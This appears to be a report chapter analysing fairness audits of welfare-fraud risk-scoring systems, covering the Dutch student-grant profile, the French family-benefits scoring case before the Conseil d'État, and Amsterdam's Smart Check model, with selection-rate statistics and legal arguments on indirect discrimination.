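The safest source of data on people's origin is a statistics office that already holds it. The authority sends the office a list of everyone in the reference population and marks who was selected. The office links the list to its own records and returns only totals for each group. Auditors tested the Dutch student-grant profile this way. The authority never learns any individual's origin, so it may not need Article 4a. If such totals are available and sufficient, an authority would also struggle to show under Article 4a that it needs individual ethnicity data.

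Aggregate statistics limit what an auditor can test. Dutch statistics on migration background are based on where people and their parents were born, so they count the grandchildren of immigrants as Dutch and do not identify Roma. Statistics offices round or withhold small numbers to protect individuals, which rules out tests on small groups. To find which criterion causes a gap, an auditor needs a new set of tables for each variant of the profile.

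If no office holds data on people's origin, software can estimate it from their names. Researchers in the United States combine names with addresses. Mistakes in these estimates usually make a disparity look smaller. Suppose the software recognises 80 per cent of group A in the invented benefits example and wrongly assigns 5 per cent of group B to group A. The selection rate is then 8 per cent for the people it labels as A and 4.25 per cent for those it labels as B, a ratio of 1.9 instead of the true 2.25.

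An audit that estimates origin from names can also overstate how often a group is checked if the profile itself responds to names, because people with recognisably foreign names then face more checks than other members of their group. The method also resembles what the Dutch tax administration did when it searched for surnames ending in "IC". An audit has a different purpose, but the authority would still have to keep the method away from its investigators.

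A voluntary survey lets people describe their own ethnicity, which they can do better than any register or algorithm. With explicit consent, such a survey is lawful for testing any kind of profile, including a rule-based one. But consent must be freely given, and claimants may fear that refusing will affect their benefits, so an independent body should ask the questions.

The main weakness of surveys is that people under investigation may not trust the authority enough to reply. If, in the same example, 20 per cent of the selected members of group A responded and 40 per cent of all other claimants did, the survey would put the selection rate at 4.7 per cent for group A and 4 per cent for group B. The ratio would fall from 2.25 to 1.2, making a serious disparity look minor. Giving more weight to the answers of selected people would not correct this, because the extra non-response is in group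 A only. A low response rate does not distort the ratio if it is the same for everyone.

### The privacy objection

The strongest reason for refusing to collect ethnicity data is that authorities have misused such data before. During the German occupation, officials used Dutch population records to find Jews. In the childcare-benefit affair, the tax administration unlawfully kept records of applicants' second nationality. People in groups that an organisation has over-investigated have good reason not to give it more information about their origin. Security measures do not fully remove the risk, since a later government can change the rules on access.

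An authority can discriminate without holding ethnicity data, as the student-grant profile showed. Without figures on origin, a claimant can hardly prove an unequal effect, and the authority can say in good faith that it knows of no problem. Refusing to collect the data therefore protects people from its misuse but makes this kind of discrimination hard to detect.

The strength of the objection depends on who would hold the data. It is weak when a statistics office returns only totals, because the office already has the records and investigators never see them. There are strong grounds for objecting to adding ethnicity to benefit files, where caseworkers could see it and a future model could use it.

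The choice is harder in countries whose official statistics do not record ethnic origin. In France, the Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity may not be based on ethnic or racial origin, though they may use objective data such as names or geographical origin. French auditors must therefore rely mainly on birthplace, nationality and estimates from names. Elsewhere, an independent body could survey a sample of the reference population, link the answers to the selection records and then delete them. This would expose far fewer people than a permanent register would, but the sample would have to be large enough to detect a modest gap, and people who had been investigated would have to be willing to answer.

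## The audits of the Dutch student-grant profile

In the Dutch student-grant case, auditors eventually received official data on students' origin, so they could measure how unequal the selection was at each stage, from the risk score to the home visit and the sanction.

Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant than those who live at home. In 2024 the difference was about €206 a month in vocational education and €165 in higher education. After a newspaper reported in 2009 that some students were abusing the higher grant, the government introduced home visits, fines and a risk profile. The education agency, DUO, used the profile from 2012 until June 2023.

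### How DUO scored and selected students

Holstege and colleagues published the formula, *E* × (*D* + *C*). *E* is a factor for the type of education. *D* is a number of points that depends on the student's age and the distance between the student's and the parents' registered addresses. *C* adds up to 30 points for certain mismatches between the ages in DUO's records and in the municipal register. DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high risk. Without a correction, the scores looked like this:

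| Type of education | Factor | Age 15–18, 2–5 km from parents | Age 23–24, 2–5 km | Age 23–24, 20–50 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocational, levels 1–2 | 1.2 | 102 | 66 | 18 |
| Vocational, levels 3–4 | 1.1 | 94 | 61 | 17 |
| Higher professional | 1.0 | 85 | 55 | 15 |
| University | 0.8 | 68 | 44 | 12 |

Two 23-year-olds who lived three kilometres from their parents could thus fall on opposite sides of the threshold because one was in vocational education and the other at university. If DUO did not know the parents' address, it gave the student a score of zero and a separate "unknown" category.

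Staff, rather than the score, decided who received a visit. They went through the students region by region, starting with the highest scores, and picked out cases using further criteria. Amnesty International's briefing *Profiled Without Protection* lists these criteria. Staff looked for students who lived close to their parents, with a relative or with an older person outside the family, who had a long journey to their school, or who shared a small home with many others. They passed over students in student housing, those living alone, married students and residents of care institutions. They also had some discretion.

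Inspectors then arrived unannounced and could ask a student to open cupboards and show clothes, toiletries and medication. If nobody was at home, they could question the neighbours. DUO only had to show it was plausible that the student did not live at the registered address, and did not have to prove that the student lived with a parent. Maureen, a former hospitality student, told Amnesty International that she had been living with her grandmother. Inspectors came several times, and her grandmother eventually let them in five days before Maureen left for an internship in Curaçao. Maureen was at her mother's at the time, and DUO accused her of abusing the grant.

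A student whom DUO found in breach had to repay about €2,000 for each year of the higher grant and could be fined up to half of that sum, or all of it for a repeat offence. A first-time offender who had received the higher grant for three years could therefore owe about €9,000.

### The journalists' survey

In June 2023 a group of Dutch news organisations, including the investigative platform Investico, reported on a survey of lawyers who had represented students against DUO over the previous ten years. According to 32 lawyers, 367 of their 376 clients, or 97.6 per cent, had a migration background. The minister stopped DUO from using the profile and told it to select students at random.

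The survey was good grounds for suspicion but a poor measure of selection. The lawyers decided which clients had a migration background. Their clients were also a small part of the people affected, since the journalists counted almost 10,000 students whom DUO had accused, more than 6,000 objections and almost 1,500 court cases. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* nevertheless presented the figure as 98 per cent of all court cases. Above all, a lawyer's client list reflects the combined effect of whom DUO visited, whom it sanctioned, who objected and who could find a lawyer. It also does not show the make-up of the reference population, everyone who received the higher grant.

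### Two audits without data on origin

The education ministry commissioned the accounting and consulting firm PwC to find out how the system had come about and whether it could discriminate. The firm held 52 interviews with current and former officials and studied about 3,500 documents. DUO held no data on students' origin, so PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024) defined the minority group as students living in neighbourhoods where a high share of residents had a migration background. PwC divided the majority's chance of selection by the minority's and treated a result below 80 per cent, which corresponds to a selection ratio above 1.25, as disproportionate. The Barcelona audit used the same United States benchmark.

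This method classifies a student of Dutch origin who rents a room in a mixed neighbourhood as a minority student, and such errors usually make a disparity look smaller. PwC concluded that it could not say with full certainty that DUO had treated like cases alike. Based on that report, the Dutch Ministry of Education (2024) told parliament on 1 March 2024 that certain groups had faced a disproportionately higher chance of a home visit, and the minister apologised.

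DUO had meanwhile hired Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit organisation that tests algorithms for bias. Its first report, *Preventing prejudice*, reached parliament on the same day. It addressed the narrower question of whether staff selected students of a certain age, education or distance from their parents more often than expected from the students' risk scores. Because this test takes the score as the standard, it can reveal where staff departed from the score, but not whether the score itself disadvantages people of a particular origin.

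### The disparity at each stage

In May 2024 Statistics Netherlands linked DUO's files to its own records and returned totals for 1,401 groups of students, rounded to the nearest ten. Until then, researchers had worked with surnames and estimates, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used the new figures to follow everyone who received the higher grant on 1 February 2014 (248,650 students) and on the same date in 2019 (50,230). The 2019 group was smaller because new students in higher education no longer received the grant after 2015.

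The table gives the share of students with a non-European migration background, meaning students who were born outside Europe or have at least one parent who was. The ratios compare their chances with those of students of Dutch origin.

| Stage | Share, 2014 | Ratio, 2014 | Share, 2019 | Ratio, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All recipients of the higher grant | 22.0% | | about 39% | |
| Scored as high risk | 36.0% | 2.0 | 37.7% | 0.9 |
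| Selected by staff | 63.2% | 6.2 | 69.1% | 3.6 |
| Visited, no breach found | 45.5% | 3.0 | 59.1% | not given |
| Breach found | 86.3% | not given | 75.8% | not given |

In 2014, students' type of education and distance from their parents caused the score's unequal effect. Students with a non-European background made up 63.3 per cent of those at the lowest vocational levels but 13.2 per cent of university students. They made up 42.1 per cent of students living within a kilometre of their parents, though not in the same postcode, and 11.1 per cent of those living more than 50 kilometres away. Age only partly offset this effect, because these students were older on average and DUO gave older students fewer points.

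The ratio of 6.2 includes the effects of both the score and the staff's choices. Algorithm Audit's counts allow us to separate the two. In 2014 staff selected 5.6 per cent of the high-risk students and about 0.4 per cent of the rest. If they had applied those rates regardless of origin, students with a non-European background would have been about 1.7 times as likely as all other students to be selected. The actual figure was 6.1, so the staff's choices multiplied the disparity by about 3.7. Staff selected roughly 1,300 more students from this group than its share of the population would imply. The score accounts for about a quarter of that surplus and the manual selection for the rest.

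This calculation somewhat understates the role of the score, because staff worked from the top of the list, and people with a non-European background made up a larger share of the "very high" category (43.5 per cent) than of the "high" one (31.2 per cent). But even if staff had chosen only from the top category and ignored everything else, about 43.5 per cent of the people selected from the high-risk group would have had a non-European background, compared with the actual share of 73.9 per cent.

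For 2019, the same calculation gives a ratio of almost exactly 1 for the score. Many students born outside Europe had parents whose address DUO did not know, so they scored zero and rarely received a visit. This offset the higher scores of students born in the Netherlands to non-European parents, who were still over-represented in the top categories. An auditor who tested only the software, and only for the group as a whole, would have found no disadvantage that year, although staff selected the group 3.6 times as often.

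It is not known why the staff's choices were so unequal. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice among individual officials, but the question was outside its remit. It pointed to the work instructions, which among other things excluded student housing and drew attention to relatives and overcrowding. PwC had found that DUO's way of selecting students could not be reproduced, so it may no longer be possible to establish the reason. In answers to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Education stressed that "bias" in these audits is a statistical term and does not imply deliberate selection, but indirect discrimination does not require intent.

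### What the findings of misuse prove

Students with a non-European background made up a large share of the breaches, which Algorithm Audit attributes mainly to excessive checking. Its own figures only partly support this. In 2014 these students received 63 per cent of the visits but made up 86 per cent of the breaches. DUO found breaches in about 60 per cent of its visits to them and 17 per cent of its visits to everyone else. In 2019 the gap was narrower, at about 51 and 32 per cent.

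This is the best argument DUO could have made for its selection, and a test of hit rates alone would not suggest that DUO had set a lower bar for this group. But a breach here means that DUO considered it plausible that a student lived elsewhere. The ministry told Amnesty International that nobody had ever evaluated how the outside inspectors worked, and Algorithm Audit could not examine whether the visits themselves were biased. DUO did uphold objections equally often whatever the student's origin, though. Only random checks could have shown how often each group broke the rule. DUO had drawn random samples in 2014 and 2017, but Algorithm Audit judged them too small for this.

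A higher hit rate would not have removed the disadvantage either. In 2014, inspectors visited 1,570 students without finding a breach, and students with a non-European background were three times as likely as those of Dutch origin to be among them.

### Why no justification stood

Checking whether students live where they say they do is a legitimate aim, but DUO had no evidence for the other steps of the test. It based the profile on practical experience. PwC found no risk analysis behind the criteria, no formal validation by an expert inside or outside the agency, and no evaluation afterwards. DUO's annual reports to the ministry were mainly financial, and its implicit target was the share of grants it converted to the lower rate. That share does not prove that the profile was suitable, because nobody compared it with what random checks would have found.

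The reasoning behind the education criterion was also weak. According to Amnesty International, DUO assumed that students at lower levels of education live away from home less often. Even if that is true, those who do register at another address are not necessarily more likely to be lying. Distance is more obviously relevant to the rule, since a student registered close to their parents can easily keep sleeping at home. But DUO would still have had to measure whether the distance criterion worked and whether a less unequal one would be enough.

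DUO did not look hard for alternatives either, according to a state commission cited in Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. One alternative was to drop the education factor. Every 23-year-old living two to five kilometres from home would then score 55 in the table of scores, below the high-risk line. When the government abolished the grant for new students in higher education in 2015, DUO considered changing the profile but decided against it, and kept giving the lowest vocational levels a higher factor than the levels above them.

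On 11 November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority published the results of its own investigation, which concluded that the algorithm was discriminatory and that DUO had breached the General Data Protection Regulation, as DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024) reports. Amnesty International objected that the authority had not fully tested the criteria against the protected characteristics and the steps of justification. This criticism matters more for future profiles than for this one, because DUO bore the burden of proof and had no evidence to put forward. Other agencies that use distance or education as criteria still do not know whether better evidence would have justified using them.

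Amnesty International also argues that the profile discriminated by socio-economic status, because it marked vocational students as suspect and they have lower incomes, poorer health and shorter life expectancy than other students. The government's apology did not cover this.

### Searching for the disadvantaged group without data on origin

Most auditors will not get figures like those from Statistics Netherlands, so Holstege and colleagues audited the profile again without data on origin to see whether software could have found the problem.

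The auditors started with the 2014 recipients and left out the 34,050 in the "unknown" category. For each of the remaining 214,599 students, the software used three characteristics (type of education, age band and distance band) and whether the profile had scored the student as high risk. It began with all students in one cluster. At each step it split the cluster in which the high-risk label varied most into two, grouping students whose three characteristics were most alike. It stopped when further splits would have made the clusters too small.

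Software that searches for differences will find some by chance. To guard against this, the researchers formed the clusters from only 80 per cent of the students and kept the rest for testing. They assigned each remaining student to the cluster with the most similar typical member, then used a chi-square test to compare each cluster's share of high-risk students with the share outside it. Because running several tests makes a chance finding more likely, they also applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5 per cent significance level by the number of tests. With three clusters, each test has to meet a level of about 1.7 per cent. In simulations with artificial data containing no real bias, the method without these safeguards reported differences that did not exist. The correction also makes each test more likely to miss a real difference.

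The software found three clusters:

| Cluster | Students | Typical members | Scored as high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | University students, often living far from their parents | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 123,203 | Mostly higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 35,042 | More often vocational students, living closer to their parents | 50% | 41% |

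The researchers added the last column after the search to check whether the software had pointed in the right direction. They used the Statistics Netherlands totals for each combination of the three characteristics and found that it had. The 2019 data gave two clusters. In one, 46 per cent of students were scored as high risk and an estimated 36 per cent had a non-European background. In the other, the figures were 17 per cent and an estimated 14 per cent. The version that Holstege and colleagues presented at a conference in 2026 reports the same 2014 results.

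The tiny p-values make the result look more impressive than it is. DUO's score was a fixed calculation from almost the same three characteristics that the software used to form the clusters, so large differences between the clusters were practically guaranteed. Anyone who read the points table could have predicted that vocational students living near their parents would score highest. The table did not show that so many of these students had a non-European background. That information came from Statistics Netherlands, and without it an auditor would have had to know or guess who attends vocational education and lives near home. The method should be more useful for a model with hundreds of inputs, whose effects nobody can read from a table.

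Holstege and colleagues accept that their tool cannot establish unlawful discrimination and is only a starting point for human experts. It also tested only the score, not the manual selection, which produced most of the disparity in 2014.

### Refunds, damages and unlawful evidence

According to Amnesty International, courts hearing students' appeals had apparently not looked into the profile themselves until the autumn of 2024. PwC's search of old cases suggests that students rarely raised the issue. DUO handled objections on paper, so officials had to search eleven years of files by hand, and they found two that touched on profiling. On 29 October 2024 the Overijssel District Court annulled a decision to withdraw a student's grant because DUO had selected the student with a discriminatory profile.

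In November 2024 the government went further than one judgment required. It decided to reverse every repayment demand and fine that resulted from the profile between 2012 and June 2023, on the ground that DUO had based them on unlawfully obtained information. Holstege and colleagues put the compensation plan at €61 million. DUO began making repayments in September 2025 and expects to finish in 2028.

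A separate scheme covers damages. In the Dutch Ministry of Education's *Schadeafhandeling na indirecte discriminatie controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2026), a letter to parliament, the minister accepted that the State is liable. DUO's decisions had breached the ban on discrimination and data protection law, and the home visits had violated students' privacy. The scheme distinguishes three groups:

- About 12,000 students received a visit but no sanction. DUO will offer them €500 each.
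- About 10,000 students had to repay money or pay a fine. They can accept €2,000 plus interest or have their individual losses assessed, which may yield less.
- Up to 4,000 students received visits during pilots between 2009 and 2012. DUO has no precise records of them, so they must come forward themselves.

The ministry expects this to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to take until 2030.

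Some of the money will go to students who really did live with their parents. The minister accepted this because the government treats all the evidence as unlawful, whatever it showed. The Central Appeals Tribunal reasoned similarly in the Almelo case, but it left the town free to investigate again by lawful means. DUO can hardly do that, since no inspector can now establish where a student lived in 2014. An authority that checks past living arrangements can therefore lose its valid findings along with the wrong ones if its selection was discriminatory.

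## The French case against the family-benefits algorithm

Auditors measured the unequal effect of the student-grant profile only after the Dutch education agency had stopped using it. In France, the national family-benefits agency, Cnaf, produced similar figures for its own scoring model while its offices were still using it. Twenty-five organisations want the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, to end the scoring.

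### How Cnaf scores households

Cnaf oversees 101 local offices, which pay family, housing and minimum-income benefits to 13.8 million households with about 32 million members. Every month a model scores each household between 0 and 1. According to Cnaf's press kit *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), the agency uses the score to find the households most at risk of having been overpaid by more than €600 over six months.

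The model is a logistic regression. Each feature of a household has an odds ratio, the factor by which it multiplies the odds of such an overpayment. Cnaf replaced its 2018 model in January 2026 and published the new one. The new model has two parts, because since March 2025 the offices have pre-filled the income declarations for two benefits. One part scores the months before that change and the other the months after it. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a court filing by the digital-rights association that leads the case, lists the odds ratios:

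| Feature of the household | Before pre-filling | After pre-filling |
|---|---|---|
| Partner without work | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Child over 19 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Benefits above €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| In-work benefit above €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Two or more changes in entitlement to the minimum income within two years | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Could declare child maintenance | 1.9 | not used |
| Income of twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |

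Because odds ratios multiply, a few ordinary features can move a household a long way up the ranking. Suppose a household's risk would otherwise be 10 per cent. If it has a child over 19 and receives more than €1,400 a month, including more than €250 of in-work benefit, the first part of the model multiplies its odds by 7.7, which raises its risk to 46 per cent.

Each office gives its inspectors a list of high-scoring files, ranked by score. In 2024 the inspectors carried out about 160,000 checks from these lists, down from 254,158 in 2021. The score triggered 6.5 per cent of the 2.5 million checks in which an inspector asked for documents or met the recipient. This figure is more useful for judging how intrusive the system is than Cnaf's figure of less than 1 per cent. Cnaf counts all 31.5 million of its checks, most of which were automatic comparisons with other authorities' data.

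### The claim before the Conseil d'État

La Quadrature du Net and 14 other associations, including Amnesty International France and the disability association APF France handicap, opened case no. 498440 on 15 October 2024 with their *Application Instituting Proceedings* (2024). They had asked Cnaf to abandon the scoring. Cnaf did not reply, which counts as a refusal under French law, and they want the court to annul that refusal. Ten more organisations, among them trade unions and European Digital Rights, later joined in support.

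None of the organisations represents an individual recipient. They rely on a French statute of 27 May 2008, which protects more traits than the EU directives do. These include family situation and vulnerability due to a person's economic situation, so the organisations can challenge the targeting of poor people as such.

Cnaf objects that being a student, being economically inactive or receiving housing benefit is not a protected trait. The claimants reply that anyone who needs a social benefit is economically vulnerable. This reply is too broad to help them, because if every recipient were vulnerable, the score could not disadvantage vulnerable recipients compared with others. But Cnaf also pays benefits to better-off families, and comparing low-income recipients with those families avoids the problem.

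### Data use and automated decisions

The claimants argue that Cnaf breaches privacy by processing too much data for what it gains. The agency scores 13.8 million households every month to select 160,000 checks a year. Until 2026 the claimants had only the code of the 2010 and 2014 versions, which counted the days on which a recipient had logged in to the website and the emails in their file, among other things. Cnaf told the court that its variables were by nature directly connected with the algorithm's purpose. Cnaf's *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025) records that the agency's new model, which leaves out such behavioural data, still found overpayments better than the 2018 model in tests. This makes it hard to see why earlier versions needed that data.

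The parties also disagree about the model's aim. The claimants argue that it is designed to find overpayments of any kind, whereas French law gives constitutional weight only to fighting fraud. They are right about the model, since its target includes overpayments caused by honest mistakes. Cnaf therefore cannot rely on the seriousness of fraud to justify home visits.

The claimants argue that the scoring is automated decision-making, citing the *SCHUFA* ruling, under which a score can itself be a decision if others draw strongly on it. Their evidence comes from a table that Cnaf filed. Within a year of the scoring, the offices had checked 28 per cent of households scoring between 0.6 and 0.7, 54 per cent of those between 0.7 and 0.8, and 63 per cent of those above 0.9. Cnaf emphasises that 37 per cent of the households scoring above 0.9 were not checked in that time, and argues that inspectors,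 who do not see the scores, decide whom to check.

Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025), the minutes of a working group of its ethics committee, weakens that defence. According to the minutes, inspectors check almost all households in the top 1 per cent, because the lists start with the highest scores. This is consistent with the 37 per cent figure only if many more than 1 per cent of households score above 0.9. The working group saw a real risk that a court would treat the score as an automated decision. A 2016 study that Cnaf commissioned from Vincent Dubois and colleagues at the University of Strasbourg also found that inspectors tended to regard selection as a presumption of fraud and to investigate accordingly.

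Cnaf's argument that the score is only a preliminary step could weaken its defence. French law allows public authorities to make some automated decisions, but only formal administrative decisions that have an author and are notified to the person. If the Conseil d'État agrees with the claimants that the score is a decision under EU law but a preparatory act under French law, this exception does not cover it.

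### The agency's study of its own model

In October 2025 Cnaf's statistics department gave the ethics committee *Les personas*, a study of the households that Cnaf's models target. Some of the claimants sit on the committee and submitted the study to the court. *Les personas* compares each household type's share of all recipients in 2024 with its share of the top 5 per cent of scores, under both the 2018 model and its successor. It also gives each type's share of the checks that the 2018 model triggered in 2024, and the share it would have had if the 5 per cent of files with the highest benefits had been selected instead.

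The figures below for the 2018 model come from La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique*, the claimants' reply of December 2025. The last column shows the selection ratio between each group and all other recipients, calculated from those figures.

| Household | All recipients | Top 5% of scores | Checks in 2024 | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single parent | 16% | 43% | 49% | 5.0 |
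| Single mother | 14% | 40% | 45% | 5.0 |
| Single father | 1% | 4% | 5% | about 5 |
| Receives the minimum income | 13% | 49% | 51% | 7.0 |
| Receives in-work benefit | 33% | 56% | 56% | 2.6 |
| Receives benefit for a disabled child | 3.1% | 5.1% | 5.9% | 2.0 |
| One adult, foreign national | 8% | 21% | 23% | 3.4 |
| Couple, both foreign nationals | 4% | 8% | 10% | 2.7 |
| Couple, both French | 29% | 16% | 17% | 0.5 |

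If each check concerned a different household, inspectors checked about 3.6 per cent of single-parent households because of their score, and 0.7 per cent of other households. The claimants also cite higher shares for people from outside the EU, but those percentages must have a different base, because the figure for single adults from outside the EU is 10.6 per cent, more than the 8 per cent for single foreign adults of any nationality.

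The claimants read the study as proof of indirect discrimination by economic situation, family situation, sex, origin and disability. In court, Cnaf disputed that its own study was reliable or significant. The claimants have the stronger argument here, because the study covers all recipients and so has no sampling error. If Cnaf considers the figures wrong, it has the data to correct them. Cnaf correctly told the committee that over-representation is a statistical observation and not a value judgement, but such an observation is enough for a presumption of discrimination.

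Cnaf argues that the model responds to the benefit rules, some of which lead to more errors than others. Among single parents, 31 per cent had a long-lasting overpayment, compared with 18 per cent of all recipients. Since single parents are 16 per cent of recipients, the rate for everyone else must be about 15.5 per cent, half the rate for single parents. Yet single parents were five times as likely as other recipients to be selected for a check. They accounted for 27 per cent of long and large overpayments and 49 per cent of checks.

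A model that selects only about 1 per cent of households can produce this gap without a double standard if the very highest risks are concentrated among single parents. To prove that this explains the gap, Cnaf would need each group's hit rate just above the cut-off, and the 31 and 18 per cent figures would have to come from random checks.

Cnaf's explanation is weaker for the other groups. It told the committee that in-work benefit carries more risk than the minimum income, but the selection ratio is 2.6 for in-work benefit and 7.0 for the minimum income. The model may be selecting people who receive the minimum income alongside irregular earnings, since those with no earnings carry little risk. The working group recommended repeating the analysis it had done on single parents for foreign nationals and for disability.

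Both sides agree that complicated rules cause many of the errors. The claimants argue that the state cannot use the complexity it created as a legitimate aim. But Cnaf's aim is to correct payments, so the complexity is more relevant to whether the checks are necessary. If simpler forms prevent the same errors, they are a less unequal alternative. One committee member proposed comparing a campaign to prevent overpayments with targeted checks, and Cnaf replied that it was still analysing the causes.

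The Défenseure des droits, France's ombudsperson for rights and equality, sided with the claimants on indirect discrimination in October 2025. She found that their evidence raised a presumption of such discrimination and that Cnaf had not shown the extra checks were necessary and appropriate. The claimants say she also found that Cnaf had failed to establish a legitimate aim, but the conclusion they quote describes good management of public money and fighting fraud as legitimate objectives.

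### Are single parents a direct target?

The claimants argue in the alternative that the model discriminates directly against women. Their evidence is that women head about 95 per cent of the single-parent households in Cnaf's records, and that the 2014 version raised the score of people who had recently separated, divorced or been widowed (odds ratio 1.85).

The claim of direct sex discrimination is the weakest of the four. Single fathers face about the same over-selection as single mothers, so the disadvantage comes from raising children alone, which is not inseparable from sex. The figures do support a claim of indirect sex discrimination, because the burden falls overwhelmingly on women.

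A claim of direct discrimination by family situation is stronger. Cnaf replies that its criteria are indispensable for calculating benefits. The claimants answer that using family situation to calculate an entitlement is harmless, but using it to raise a risk score is not. The working group cleared one disputed variable, the work status of the recipient and partner, because 98 per cent of single parents fall into its neutral category. But the new model also multiplies the odds by 1.9 for households that could declare child maintenance, whether or not they have declared any. These payments go to separated parents, so the variable is close to family situation.

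### The 2026 model and the debate on random checks

Cnaf excluded nationality, gender, address and place of residence from the new model, as well as earlier checks and disputes. It kept economic situation, which it calls unavoidable. The score now combines 17 variables for the months before pre-filling with 11 for the months after, and from March 2027 only the 11 will count. One of them is whether a recipient has lowered the pre-filled income figures. According to Cnaf, lowering them by €150 in at least two declarations is associated with a risk 2.9 times as high, and most such corrections are wrong. The score will also rise for recipients who correctly lower an inflated figure.

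The exclusions had little effect on the outcome. Single parents made up 43 per cent of the top 5 per cent of scores under the 2018 model. They make up 43 per cent under the first part of the new model and 40 per cent under the second.

Cnaf looks for overpayments because recipients and offices eventually correct about 90 per cent of underpayments, but only 40 per cent of overpayments. This is a sound reason to target overpayments, and inspectors must also deal with any underpayments they find. But targeting overpayments also means that the groups with the highest scores are the most likely to end up with a debt.

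The working group considered random selection the only alternative to variables that reflect a household's economic situation, and noted that this would mean giving up the model. But Cnaf could also drop the variables that add most to the disparity and least to the results, fill part of the lists by lot, or target larger overpayments. The working group asked what a threshold of €1,000 would change, but answering would have required building a new model, which it considered disproportionate.

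In court, Cnaf argued that random selection would also put more pressure on some populations than on others. That is true, but every group of recipients would then face the same pressure.

The working group also expected single parents' share of checks to fall as the number of checks increased. By its estimate, they would make up about half of 138,000 checks (1 per cent of households) but 40 to 43 per cent of 690,000. The number of single parents checked would still rise, from about 69,000 to between 276,000 and 297,000.

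### What the Conseil d'État has to decide

The written phase closed at the end of January 2026, and La Quadrature du Net (2026) expected a hearing that spring. No ruling or referral to the EU's Court of Justice appears to have been published by early December 2026.

The Conseil d'État must first settle who bears the burden of proof. Cnaf argues that the burden shifts only when identified victims sue. The claimants cite Court of Justice rulings since *Feryn* (2008) that let associations rely on the shift without a named victim. But the EU's 1978 directive on equal treatment of men and women in social security has no rule shifting the burden. The claimants therefore want the Conseil d'État, if it has doubts, to ask the Court of Justice whether the shift applies under that directive and whether organisations that represent no direct victim can rely on it. A referral would suspend the French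 case, and the answers would guide courts throughout the EU. Cnaf's position in court is hard to reconcile with the minutes of its own working group, which state that Cnaf has to prove its models do not discriminate.

The court must also decide which model to judge. The refusal at issue dates from 2024, when Cnaf used the 2018 model, whose code it had declined to release. The access-to-documents commission had upheld that decision because disclosure could help people evade fraud checks. The claimants want the court to order Cnaf to produce the code and coefficients, and to treat their allegations as established if Cnaf does not. If they lose on the older model, they ask the court to end the scoring from 1 January 2026 because of the new model. Cnaf published the new model's code five days before it filed a brief defending the secrecy of the version in use.

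If the presumption of discrimination stands, Cnaf must justify the disparity by showing that no selection method with a smaller disparity would work nearly as well. The automated-decision claim does not depend on that evidence, so the court could strike down the scoring without ruling on discrimination, much as the Dutch court did with SyRI.

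## Fairness tests of welfare models in Amsterdam, Britain and Sweden

Amsterdam tested a welfare model for unequal effects during development and dropped it after a live trial. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), like Cnaf, has tested a model already in use, while in Sweden journalists did the testing.

### Amsterdam's choice of measure

Amsterdam's caseworkers screened each welfare application and passed doubtful ones to enforcement staff, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The city wanted a model, Smart Check, to do this first screening instead. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

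In January 2023 Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for the code and documents, and the city complied at once. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual files, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses these figures.

Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, none of them gender or ethnic background. They included details of housing, income, assets and earlier benefits, according to the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to enforcement staff. The city trained the model on past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of cases. The city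 admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation.

The original model gave these results:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Hit rate | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Share of the whole group flagged without cause | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city chose the third measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected comparing errors only among flagged people because it thought this reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. The choice is defensible as policy, but it does not match the legal test. Because selection is the disadvantage, a claimant would start with the selection rates, which give a ratio of 1.5. The city could then cite the hit rates in its defence, since the model was right more often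 about non-Dutch applicants.

The figures also imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applications in this test and 47 per cent of the Dutch ones were worth investigating. Because these shares are so far above the caseworkers' 7 per cent, the rates in the table are a poor guide to how many ordinary applicants the model would flag.

### Reweighting and the live pilot

Before using the model, Amsterdam ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely than Dutch citizens to be flagged wrongly, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Caseworkers had a different bias. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants apparently less often than Dutch ones.

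This comparison bears on necessity because screening by caseworkers was clearly a feasible alternative and was less unequal by nationality than the model. The city would have needed much better results from the model to justify replacing caseworkers.

Amsterdam tried to correct the model by reweighting the training data, so that some files counted for more than others. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of files from Western and non-Western nationals, and 45 per cent of the Western files and 60 per cent of the non-Western files carry the label. Counting each labelled Western file as 1.17 files and each labelled non-Western file as 0.875, with opposite adjustments to the unlabelled files, makes the labelled share 52.5 per cent in both groups. Inputs that merely distinguish the two groups are then less useful for predicting the label.

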